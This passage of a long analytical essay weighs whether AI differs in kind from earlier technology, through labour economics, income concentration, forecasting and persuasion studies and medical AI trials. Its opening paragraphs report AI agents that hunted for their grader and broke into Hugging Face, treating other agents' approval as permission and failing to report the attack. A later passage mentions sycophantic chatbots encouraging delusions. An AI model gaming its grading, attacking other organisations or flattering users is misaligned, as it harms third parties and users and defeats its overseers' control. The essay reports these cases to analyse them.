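Sienicki and Sienicki take a position between the two sides. They think it is hard to defend the claim that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology, since automated planning, adaptive control, learning from feedback and the copying of software all have long histories. In their view, AI differs because a general-purpose model makes it easier to combine these abilities in one system, connect them to outside action and use them for many kinds of task. They add that this doesn't show that AI will cause a catastrophe.

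The attack on Hugging Face depended on the parts of agency working together. Agents that could not adjust to obstacles would have failed their impossible tasks and stopped. Without tools, they could not have reached another company. If they had not guessed how they would be graded, they would have had no reason to look for the grader. One objection is that nearly every invention is a new combination, and few people would call a smartphone different in kind for joining a telephone, a camera and a map. But a smartphone's parts depend less on each other, since its camera still takes pictures the way other cameras do.

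That guess involves the part of agency with the weakest precedents, a system's ability to take its own situation into account. Sienicki and Sienicki's comparison with conventional technology covers adaptation, planning, generalisation, tool use, copying and help with research, but not this ability. It is hard to think of a machine before AI that had it without an engineer writing the rule. So at least one part of agency seems to be nearly new, as well as the combination.

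Corporations have had the full combination for centuries, and societies control them fairly well with auditors, courts and regulators. They didn't have to solve alignment for corporations first, which is a good argument for Kapoor and Narayanan's view. But those controls depend heavily on the people inside, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go to prison. A company that assigned 700 employees to break into another firm would probably have an informer within days. Some of the few agents that considered reporting the attack wrote that they had nobody to tell, and they didn't look for anyone. Developers could easily give agents a way to report, but agents that treat other agents' approval as permission may not use it.

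## What imitating human thought does to the demand for labour

Employees get paid and can refuse an order because their employer needs them. Machines have taken over people's work for more than two centuries without ending the need for workers. AGI might end that need, since by definition it could do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, and perhaps new kinds of work as soon as they appeared.

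### Why earlier automation did not end work

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) explain the history with a model in which every product requires a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work. But the product also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend their savings on something else. Both create work in the tasks that people still do. New tasks also appear that only people can do at first. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of old tasks displacement and the arrival of new ones reinstatement.

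Suppose a workshop makes chairs in ten tasks, pays $10 in wages for each task and sells the chairs at cost. A machine then takes over four of the tasks at $2.50 each. Later, customers start paying for two new services that only people can provide, such as fitting a chair to the buyer's back.

| Stage | Wages per chair | Price | Chairs sold | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all ten tasks | $100 | $100 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
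| Machines do four of them | $60 | $70 | 1,300 | $78,000 |
| People add two new tasks | $80 | $90 | 1,250 | $100,000 |
| Machines learn the new tasks | $60 | $75 | 1,400 | $84,000 |
| Machines do everything | $0 | $30 | 3,000 | $0 |

Cheaper chairs bring in more customers, but not enough to replace the lost wages. Total wages recover only once the new tasks are added. In the last row, lower costs still raise demand, and the workshop sells three times as many chairs as it did at the start, but it employs nobody, so the added demand creates no work for people.

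Historically, growing demand and new tasks have both helped offset the work lost to machines. The economist Brian Albrecht recounts James Bessen's research on textiles in *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026). Power looms reduced the labour in each yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that employment in the industry rose for decades, and fell only when demand grew too slowly to make up for the labour saved. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) reports that 60% of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But new tasks are not guaranteed to keep up with displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades partly because machines were displacing workers faster while fewer new tasks appeared.

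AGI threatens reinstatement. When machines took over manual work, people moved to work that needed more thought. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes this as climbing a cognitive ladder, and suspects that there may be no rungs left once machines can think. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, likewise points out that AGI could do any new tasks as well as the old ones. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs mostly recombine very small tasks that people were already doing. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, has to decide what output is wanted, write a request, read the result and judge whether to try again. People were doing each of these things long before AI, so a machine that had mastered them all could do the new job as soon as it existed.

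That would be a difference in kind. Steam engines and computers created work for people because there were so many tasks the machines could not do. But the conclusion depends on how machines learn new tasks. If developers have to pay for new recordings and tests in every trade, it might take several years for a machine to take over each new task from people, and a steady supply of new tasks would still provide a lot of employment.

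### Leontief's horses

The Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief thought in the early 1980s that the historical pattern was about to fail. He wrote in 1982 that machines were beginning to take over "the functions of the human nervous system" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, as horses had on farms.

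Brynjolfsson and McAfee recount in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express. That growth did not protect them from the internal combustion engine, which could do nearly everything a horse did, and by 1960 only three million were left.

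Tractors replaced horses slowly, however. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, most farms in 1940 still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor and no animals. In 1915 a farming magazine assured readers that the tractor would merely take the heavy burdens off the horse, which was roughly true of tractors at the time. So if people and AI work well together for a period, it is hard to tell from that whether the arrangement will last.

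Brynjolfsson and McAfee think Leontief overlooked some important differences between people and horses. People want to deal with other people, for example in a restaurant or with a therapist. They can also own capital, so they can have an income without selling their labour. Alaska pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend, $1,884 in 2014, from a fund built on oil revenue. Unlike horses, people can also vote, as Alaskans did for that fund, and they might revolt if their government let them become poor.

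These are good reasons to think that people won't end up like horses, but only the wish for human company has much to do with the demand for labour. The others concern how people might live if that demand collapsed. Owning capital would help some people far more than others, since the poorest half of the population generally owns about 5% of the wealth. For most of that half, the vote would matter more than savings, but it would help them only as far as the government was willing to respect it.

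### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap is named after Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person. AI that copies what workers already do substitutes for them, and they lose bargaining power over pay and eventually in politics. If AI instead lets workers do something new, it complements them, so they remain indispensable and can demand a share of the gains. Society falls into the trap if machines replace so many people that those without power cannot regain it.

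Much of this argument is about who owns knowledge. No single brain can hold everything needed to run even a medium-sized business, so useful knowledge has always been spread among many people, and so has the power that comes with it. A nurse who moves to another hospital, for example, takes their experience with them. But a company can own a model that has learned the nurse's skills, copy it and sell it.

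Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation misses opportunities to create new things. If the mythical craftsman Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would no longer have had to work, but they would still have had clay pots and bloodletting, not modern medicine. Most of the value created since then came from new goods. Engineers still tend to choose imitation because people's ability to do a task proves that it is possible. Managers like it because wages are usually their biggest expense, and it is easier to fit a machine into an existing process than to design a new process.

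*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, a 2025 reply, calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and poorly tested, and objects that talk of a trap hides the possibility of democratic control over the technology. Brynjolfsson's own examples show that whether a machine extends people or replaces them often depends on which people one asks about. He praises Amazon for reinventing the bookshop instead of installing robot cashiers, but a shop assistant who lost a job to Amazon was no better off for that. A bulldozer makes its driver's time more valuable and also replaces dozens of people who dug with shovels.

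Machines can also replace workers without imitating them, as tractors replaced horses. AI systems trained on problems with checkable answers find proofs by methods nobody showed them, and a mathematician may need to worry more about those systems than about a chatbot that copies a mathematician's style. Designing AI to be unlike people therefore isn't enough to protect workers' bargaining power. But Brynjolfsson is right that this power depends on being hard to replace, and imitation is an especially cheap way to replace people, because employers can put the machine into an existing job.

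### Proofs, letters and a living wage

Some economists reply that people would have work even if machines were better at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, usually credited to David Ricardo. Under this principle, who should do a task depends on what each side gives up by doing it. People have limited time and AI has limited compute (Econlib, *AI and Comparative Advantage*), so it can make sense to leave a task to people even if AI would do it better.

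Suppose an hour of compute can produce 100 proofs or 20 letters, and an hour of human work can produce 1 proof or 2 letters. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to write a letter, it could produce five proofs, while the person could produce only half a proof. The person and the owner of the compute can therefore both gain if the person writes letters and trades them for proofs. At two proofs per letter, the person gets four proofs for an hour's work instead of one, and the owner gives up two proofs for each letter instead of five.

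Suppose companies build so much compute that an hour of it costs $1 and they can spare some for letters. A machine-written letter then costs 5 cents, so nobody will pay a person more than that for one. A person who writes two letters an hour earns 10 cents an hour.

| Price of an hour of compute | Price of a proof | Price of a letter | Human earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
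| $20 | $0.20 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| $1 | $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.10 |

Once machines write some of the letters, a person earns a tenth of the price of an hour of compute for each hour of letter-writing, because that hour saves a tenth of an hour of compute. Both sides still gain from trade in every row, so comparative advantage still holds, but the person may not earn a living wage. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* points out that the principle does not predict wages or the number of jobs. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

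The economics writer Noah Smith started a long argument with an article on this subject. He later clarified in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that he had called such jobs possible, not certain. Comparative advantage can't support a much stronger claim.

In every row of the table, an hour's pay buys ten proofs or two letters, so the person is no poorer in things that compute can make. But they can no longer afford anything whose price hasn't fallen with the price of compute. If machines make food and housing almost as cheap as proofs, 10 cents an hour might be enough to live on. However, food and housing need land, and the owner of a data centre or solar farm may be able to pay more for that land than a person on 10 cents an hour.

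### Korinek and Suh's race between machines and tasks

Economists have built these ideas into models of the whole economy. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot. As computing power grows, machines can take on more complex tasks. The economy needs all the tasks together, so work that only people can do is a bottleneck, and bottlenecks are well paid. (Jones and Tonetti likewise expect such "weak links" to slow growth for a long time.)

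Wages then depend on whether companies build machines fast enough to keep people scarce. If *K* is the amount of work the existing machines could do, *L* is the amount people could do, and Φ (phi) is the share of tasks that machines are able to do, then labour stays scarce as long as

*K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)*

If machines and people have equal capacity, labour stops being scarce when machines can do half the tasks. If machines have ten times the capacity of people, this happens when they can do ten elevenths of the tasks, or about 91%. Past that point there are too many people for the tasks that only people can do. Some have to take work that a machine could do, and since workers in the basic model are interchangeable, everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns.

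Wages can fall abruptly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much machine capacity as labour, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards drop by about 85%. When wages reach their lowest point, machines still cannot do roughly a tenth of tasks. In this model, rising wages are therefore poor evidence that automation will never lower them.

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures.

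| Future | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A steady 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Everything by year 20 | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Everything by year 5 | They collapse after about three years |
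| A burst of automation | Many tasks soon, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Korinek and Suh's results depend mostly on what they assume about the hardest tasks. If there is no limit to how complex human work can be, and enough of it is very complex, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it. Nobody knows which is true, but a limit is plausible because the brain is finite.

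Korinek and Suh also examine what could protect wages or lower them. If machines suddenly become able to do many tasks, scarce compute can protect workers for a while, because people keep doing those tasks until companies have built the chips, and their wages fall gradually as the chips arrive. Society might also reserve jobs such as priest and judge for people, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep labour scarce. A government could also slow automation, which keeps wages growing in their simulation, but the economy eventually gives up nearly all the output it could have had. If the supply of something like land or minerals stays fixed, wages eventually fall even if some tasks can always be done only by people. Automating research has the opposite effect and raises wages along with everything else. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to occur but don't combine them in one model,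 so they can't determine which is stronger.

The basic model has only one household, which supplies all the labour and owns all the machines. When wages collapse, this household gets richer, because its income from machines grows faster than its wages fall. Real households own very different amounts of capital, so the same collapse could make some rich and leave others with almost nothing.

### Restrepo's wage in units of compute

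In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out the long run in more detail. He helped to develop the task model and is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He assumes that machines will be able to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute and that the supply of compute will grow without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, which doesn't. On these assumptions, he shows that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people, but only because it isn't worth using compute on.

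Wages then have a ceiling:

*highest possible wage = value of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to do the same work*

If renting the chips to replace an hour of an accountant's work costs $30, the accountant can earn at most $30 an hour. If better software cuts that cost to $3, the accountant's maximum wage falls to $3 too. The limit also applies to work that only humans do, because if it paid more, somebody would automate it. As compute grows, output grows but wages level off, so workers' share of income falls towards zero.

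Yet Restrepo also proves that if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages will be no lower than they were before AGI. A small group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. They would go if they could earn more there, so wages outside must be at least as high as wages in the zone. But if the workers also need land and energy, they have to compete for them with the AGI economy and may not be able to afford them.

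Restrepo's result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages because the two use different baselines. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall from a peak that earlier machines made possible to the level they would have with no automation. Restrepo finds that workers are no worse off than in an economy without compute, which can be true even if wages are far below that peak. Restrepo's result also applies to workers as a whole, so particular workers can still lose badly. Those losses come gradually if a shortage of chips limits automation. If chips are plentiful and the methods arrive one at a time, a profession can lose its wage premium suddenly.

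Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations a second, and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. On these figures, the computers together match 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so labour should be safe for quite a while. But Chan and colleagues estimate that a single AI company could already run the equivalent of millions of researchers if AI matched experts at the job and cost about what it does now. The estimates differ because doing a job may take much less computing than a brain uses. If Chan and colleagues are closer to the truth, a shortage of computing power protects workers less than the comparison with brains suggests.

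### Work that people want other people to do

Albrecht thinks the comparison with horses fails mainly because people can shift their spending to other things. When manufacturing became cheaper, Americans spent more on health care, education and restaurants, which employ a lot of people for each dollar of sales. Economists attributed over 75% of this shift to higher incomes, and less to changes in prices. If AI makes people richer, they may therefore buy more human services even though machine services are cheaper. In one experiment, buyers valued a human artwork 44% more when others could not have it, compared with 21% for an AI artwork.

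He then tries to put a floor under the demand for labour. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy, and at least 30% of the spending on the rest pays for human work. The labour share would be at least

*0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%*

Both numbers are assumptions, so a 4.5% labour share isn't really a floor. Albrecht claims only that the share wouldn't be zero, not that 4.5% would be pleasant. It would be a drastic fall from today's share, which is about half of American income. National income would have to grow about elevenfold to restore total pay to its present level.

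The economist Philip Trammell, whom Albrecht treats as his best opponent, expects even this share to shrink because AI will keep inventing new things to buy, which will compete with human services for money and time. Original Coca-Cola once had half of the American soda market, but its share fell below 20% as other drinks appeared, even though many people still liked it. Albrecht replies that AI would have to draw spending away from every human service at once. That is true for labour demand to fall to zero, but a smaller fall could still leave many people unable to earn a living, and it would only require most human services to lose spending.

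### What the employment figures can show

The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of Americans to study employment after generative AI became widely used. They found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people used AI mainly to automate tasks, which fits the Turing Trap.

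The economists mainly compare jobs within the same company, so a bad year for the whole company can't explain the result. But something other than AI could have affected the same young workers at the same time. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The pattern also appears when the economists exclude technology companies, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The study is good evidence that something hurt beginners in exposed jobs, and AI is a leading possible cause.

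Other studies find very little effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots earned and worked about as much as they would have otherwise, and the data ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two. This design is good at detecting changes in the pay of people who already have jobs, but much worse at detecting when companies decide not to advertise jobs, which is how beginners would be most likely to lose out.

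The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) compares the mix of occupations across the American economy before and after ChatGPT. The mix had been changing only slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet arrived, and some of that change began before ChatGPT. A comparison this broad can rule out a rapid, economy-wide upheaval, but a few hundred thousand missing entry-level jobs would barely show up in it, so all three studies could be right. They all rely on data from 2025 or earlier and therefore provide little evidence about agents that can work alone for days.

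The national labour share is the measure closest to what the growth models predict, but the least useful for identifying AI's effect. In the United States it has fallen a good deal since about 1970, the direction Restrepo predicts, but most of that fall came before generative AI. Because the share divides one national total by another, it cannot separate AI from other causes such as trade or the market power of large companies. The AI boom could even lower the share without replacing any workers, because chipmakers earn enormous profits with relatively few employees.

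Total pay can rise even when the labour share falls. If the share fell from 50% to 49.6% in a year when national income grew by 2%, total pay would still rise by about 1.2%. Albrecht thinks this may be happening now, with national income growing faster than the labour share is shrinking.

So far the figures fit a technology that, like earlier automation, reduces demand for particular workers but not total demand for labour. They are also consistent with Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages hold up until late in the process. The pay of displaced workers in their next jobs would be more revealing. If they keep finding work at similar pay, reinstatement is still operating, but if each move is to a worse job, it may be failing.

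### Who would own the income

If most income goes to the owners of compute, it matters a great deal who they are. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, explores an outcome he considers unlikely but catastrophic, in which a few companies and their allied governments control most of the world's economy. He thinks AI could concentrate income more than factories did because a company can sell the same system everywhere at once and AI would supply a large part of the world's mental labour. A car factory needs local workers and competes with other car makers, whereas a leading AI company could do the accounting, programming and design work for every car maker.

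In Carvalho's account, governments eager for growth and afraid of foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies use this treatment to absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics, and to become partners of the security services. They can then punish a firm or a whole country by cutting off access, which would be like a national strike in which all the workers obey one employer.

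Carvalho admits that this route to power depends on how hard the leading systems are to copy. Competitors can now often match them within months, which would limit how much the leaders could charge. But competition among AI companies would mainly lower the price of machine labour, which helps customers without raising the wages of people who sell the same kind of labour.

Carvalho's political argument doesn't depend on a monopoly. The rich have always needed other people to work in their businesses and fight in their armies. He credits this dependence with much of the modern welfare state, which governments built partly to head off revolution. If machines could do the work and the fighting, elites would have less reason to pay for schools or a basic income. Restrepo reaches a similar point from his growth model. He notes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped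 working, but that after AGI, "we would not be missed". If he is right, strikes would no longer give workers any leverage.

The vote and the threat of revolt may depend on the same bargaining power that AGI would remove, which is a serious problem for Brynjolfsson and McAfee's reply to Leontief. Governments that live on oil revenue also have less need of their citizens' work and taxes, and many of them are autocracies. But Norway and Alaska, which had elected governments before the oil money arrived, share it widely. This suggests that institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens economically, at least if those institutions are already strong. The precedent is imperfect because Norwegians and Alaskans still had jobs.

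Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from the gains or treating compute as a public resource like land. Brynjolfsson and McAfee propose a "robot dividend" modelled on Alaska's. If Carvalho is right about why elites share, people would have a better chance of winning a legal claim to the income from compute while employers still need them than after they have been replaced.

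## What happens to human judgement when machines advise and decide

If machines replace people at work, a law could guarantee those people an income, but it couldn't so easily give back the decisions they used to make, such as whether to treat a patient, approve a loan or send someone to prison. AI can now advise on nearly all such decisions. If people mostly follow the advice, they may lose the ability to decide for themselves, which they would need whenever the advice was bad.

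### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide a decision into prediction, which means working out what is likely to happen, and judgement, which means working out how much each possible result matters. They treat AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. They expect this to make human judgement more valuable, because a prediction is little use to someone who doesn't know what they want.

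Take a doctor who isn't sure whether a patient has a disease. Treatment would do a sick patient an amount of good *B* and a healthy patient an amount of harm *C*. If *p* is the chance that the patient is sick, treatment does more good than harm on average when

*p × B > (1 − p) × C*

which rearranges to

*p > C / (B + C)*

With *B* = 9 and *C* = 1, the doctor should treat anyone whose chance of disease is above 10%, even though about nine in ten patients just above that line are healthy. A machine may well predict *p*, the chance of disease, better than the doctor can, but setting *B* and *C* takes judgement. A patient who dreads the side effects might put the harm, *C*, at 6, which raises the threshold to 40%, and no data about the disease could show that this patient is mistaken.

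If decisions always divided this neatly, AI would be a complement to human judgement, rather like a better thermometer.

### Learning values from past choices

The division is neat only as long as somebody chooses *B* and *C* separately. Suppose a company instead trains a system on thousands of old cases, each consisting of a patient's symptoms and what the doctor did. If the doctors treated everyone whose chance of disease was above 10%, the system will learn to recommend treatment above 10%. Nobody has told it how good or harmful the treatment is, but its recommendations contain an answer. Anyone who knows the threshold *t* can work backwards:

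*C / B = t / (1 − t) = 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9*

The records don't show why the doctors chose that threshold. They may have weighed the benefit against the harm, or feared a lawsuit over a missed case. Or they may have overestimated the chance of disease, treating at 10% when they thought it was 30%. The system learns the same rule in all three cases, and keeps it when circumstances change. If a new drug had worse side effects, so that *C* rose to 3, the threshold should rise to 25%, but the system would go on recommending treatment at 10% until someone noticed.

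Language models pick up values in this way on a much larger scale, from what people have written and from the raters who choose between pairs of answers. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city usually gets a single recommendation that combines a prediction about the job with a view on how much money matters compared with friends.

People built their values into machines and formulas before AI. Whoever sets the cut-off for a credit score decides how many good customers the bank should turn away to avoid a bad one. But that person sets it for one purpose and can say what the cut-off is. A language model will weigh up almost anything for almost anyone without a person having set a cut-off. So AI can take over judgement, in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's sense, as well as prediction. Taking over judgement is closer to a difference in kind than better prediction would be.

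### Weizenbaum's objection

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, argued that people should refuse to hand some tasks and decisions to computers, even if computers could do them well. He had psychotherapy and the courts in mind. The AI researcher John McCarthy had said there was nothing judges know that people could not tell a computer.

Weizenbaum gave more than one reason for keeping some decisions from computers. He thought that computers lacked wisdom, because people learn much of what they know by having a body and growing up among other people. That is partly a claim about what machines can do, so evidence could overturn it. He also thought that some decisions require respect and understanding between people. However well a machine scores on tests, a prisoner may still be entitled to a sentence from somebody who knows what prison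 would mean to them and who can answer for the decision.

If human judges got 20 cases in 100 wrong and a machine got 10 wrong, accepting the objection and keeping the human judges would mean ten more injustices in every 100 cases. People do sometimes accept more errors so that humans make the decision. Few defenders of juries, for example, think that twelve strangers are the most accurate way to decide a case. But accepting more errors is much easier to defend for a criminal trial than for an X-ray, where the patient mainly wants to know whether the bone is broken.

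### Forecasting against professionals

How often people will face that choice depends on whether machines decide better than people do. One test is political forecasting, where Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people. In AI as Normal Technology, they add that a trained team with fairly simple software can extract almost everything useful from the available information.

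Their prediction looked very safe in mid-2025. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which ten professional forecasters and many AI bots answer the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one, does the same for the ten best bots, and scores the two against each other. Wilson (2026) published the latest score on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

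| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean the two sides did equally well. The gap of 0.26 points is far too small to distinguish from luck. In the summer, four professionals still beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

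A different comparison uses superforecasters, the unusually accurate forecasters whom Philip Tetlock identified. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100 and answering 50-50 to everything earns 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. All three scores are closer to 50 than to 100, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that chance limits how well anyone can forecast.

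Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the announcement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a lot to lose, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to revise, although they normally argue with each other and update their forecasts. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, and only a statistical adjustment makes the two sets of results comparable. Some questions also came with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August, including the superforecasters, and found none that clearly beat the price it was given. On those questions, the benchmark may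 largely measure whether forecasters stay close to the market price.

The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence because the professionals answer the same questions as the AI in the same months, so the baseline isn't out of date. They also suggest that the two are about equal. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes a little further and says that AI now equals or beats the best people on standard questions. He admits two weaknesses. The first is in conditional questions, which ask what will happen if somebody does a particular thing, and which decision-makers need answered. AI did significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and experts he talked to think it is still behind the best superforecasters on them. The second is that human and AI forecasters have both kept underestimating AI itself. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem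 that year, and in November the Lean community certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of one, the Riemann hypothesis.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has narrowly survived, because the bots have matched human forecasters without meaningfully outperforming them. They reasoned that people are near the limit of what anyone can foresee. If so, the bots should stop improving at about this point. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls this the prediction of theirs that he has thought about longest without finding a decisive refutation, and expects a clear answer by the middle of 2028. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) sees signs that the bots have room to improve. Some of their faults are as simple as failing to open certain web pages. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, which makes one of the bots, and a year earlier he had thought AI could not compete.

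### When a forecast is cheap

Even if AI systems only match human forecasters, they let more people get a forecast. Alexander asked one AI system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources, and charged him $8. A human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. A team of superforecasters would normally take weeks and charge thousands of dollars, so hardly anyone would have asked one this question.

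De Neufville also now thinks that judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to believe. People often rely on a feel for how things tend to go because the full analysis would take too long. Preseen's agent can do that analysis. It read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. "Judgement" here means something like an experienced guess, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would call prediction. The agent has taken over a part of forecasting that looked like judgement only because people had to do it by instinct.

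Alexander also asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He cared about the question, and people who share his concerns have put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty. He decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at, and he admits that he rejected them "the first time they really challenge my worldview".

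He may have been right, but he could have kept going without rejecting the number. By the formula for the doctor, a 1% chance is worth pursuing if the benefit of success would be more than 99 times the harm of failure. Somebody who thinks the treaty might prevent a catastrophe could accept the forecast and carry on. The forecaster gave only the chance of success and left him to weigh the benefit against the harm, so he would be mistaken to read the 1% as advice to give up.

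### Persuasion

Kapoor and Narayanan also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest. This matters for human judgement because people would have very little of it left to exercise if an adviser could talk them into anything.

AI already changes people's opinions more effectively than human experts do in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers asked people how far they agreed with a position on British policy, had them exchange messages with either an AI or a human persuader, and then asked again. The human experts, who included elite debaters, had large cash incentives and time to prepare, and some returned for a second study after about eight hours of extra coaching. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade by providing information. Changing one's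 mind after hearing relevant facts is good judgement if the facts are true, so this result isn't alarming in itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier studies in which AI did better than political consultants, and notes that such experiments don't record how often a model uses manipulative tricks.

Opinions are also a poor guide to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 people and found that a conversation with an AI could persuade them to sign real petitions and donate to charity. But the AI's effect on their opinions had no visible connection with its effect on their actions. If an AI changes people's stated agreement more than debaters do, we may therefore still know little about its effect on behaviour.

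Signing a petition isn't against anyone's interest either. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) comes closer to testing persuasion against a person's interest. The researchers gave each participant a set of values and paid them a dollar for choosing the policy that fitted those values best. Another participant, or OpenAI's model o3, then tried to talk them into a different policy. The paper concludes that language models can persuade people without planning around what those people know and want. But the human persuaders were ordinary people recruited online, and the people they tried to persuade had only a dollar at stake.

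None of these experiments compares AI with trained people at persuading someone to do something actually harmful, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve one that did, so the prediction about persuasion is still mostly untested. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the effects that surprised most observers came from chatbots that agree with their users too readily, in some cases encouraging delusions. Flattery doesn't take superhuman skill, and it damages judgement because the user doesn't hear the objections a friend would have made.

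### Doctors with the AI on and off

Medicine has better evidence, because hospitals record what doctors find. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Radiologists who used AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although chance could explain that difference.

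The trial shows that radiologists with AI do better than radiologists without it, but it doesn't show how those with AI would do if they lost it after a few years. Budzyń and colleagues looked at a similar question in a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards. The difference is six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

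Perhaps the doctors had got used to the marks and looked less carefully when there weren't any. But the patients before and after were different people, and nobody randomly chose which doctors would get used to AI. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found growths in 25.3% of patients, which is less than they had found by themselves before, so something else may have changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a very short time to forget how. A lapse of attention seems more likely than a lost skill, and it would be easier to reverse.

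The Swedish and Polish results are compatible, because a doctor can perform better with a machine while becoming worse at working without it. Whether the benefit outweighs the loss depends on how often the machine is unavailable or wrong.

### Students who have nothing to lose yet

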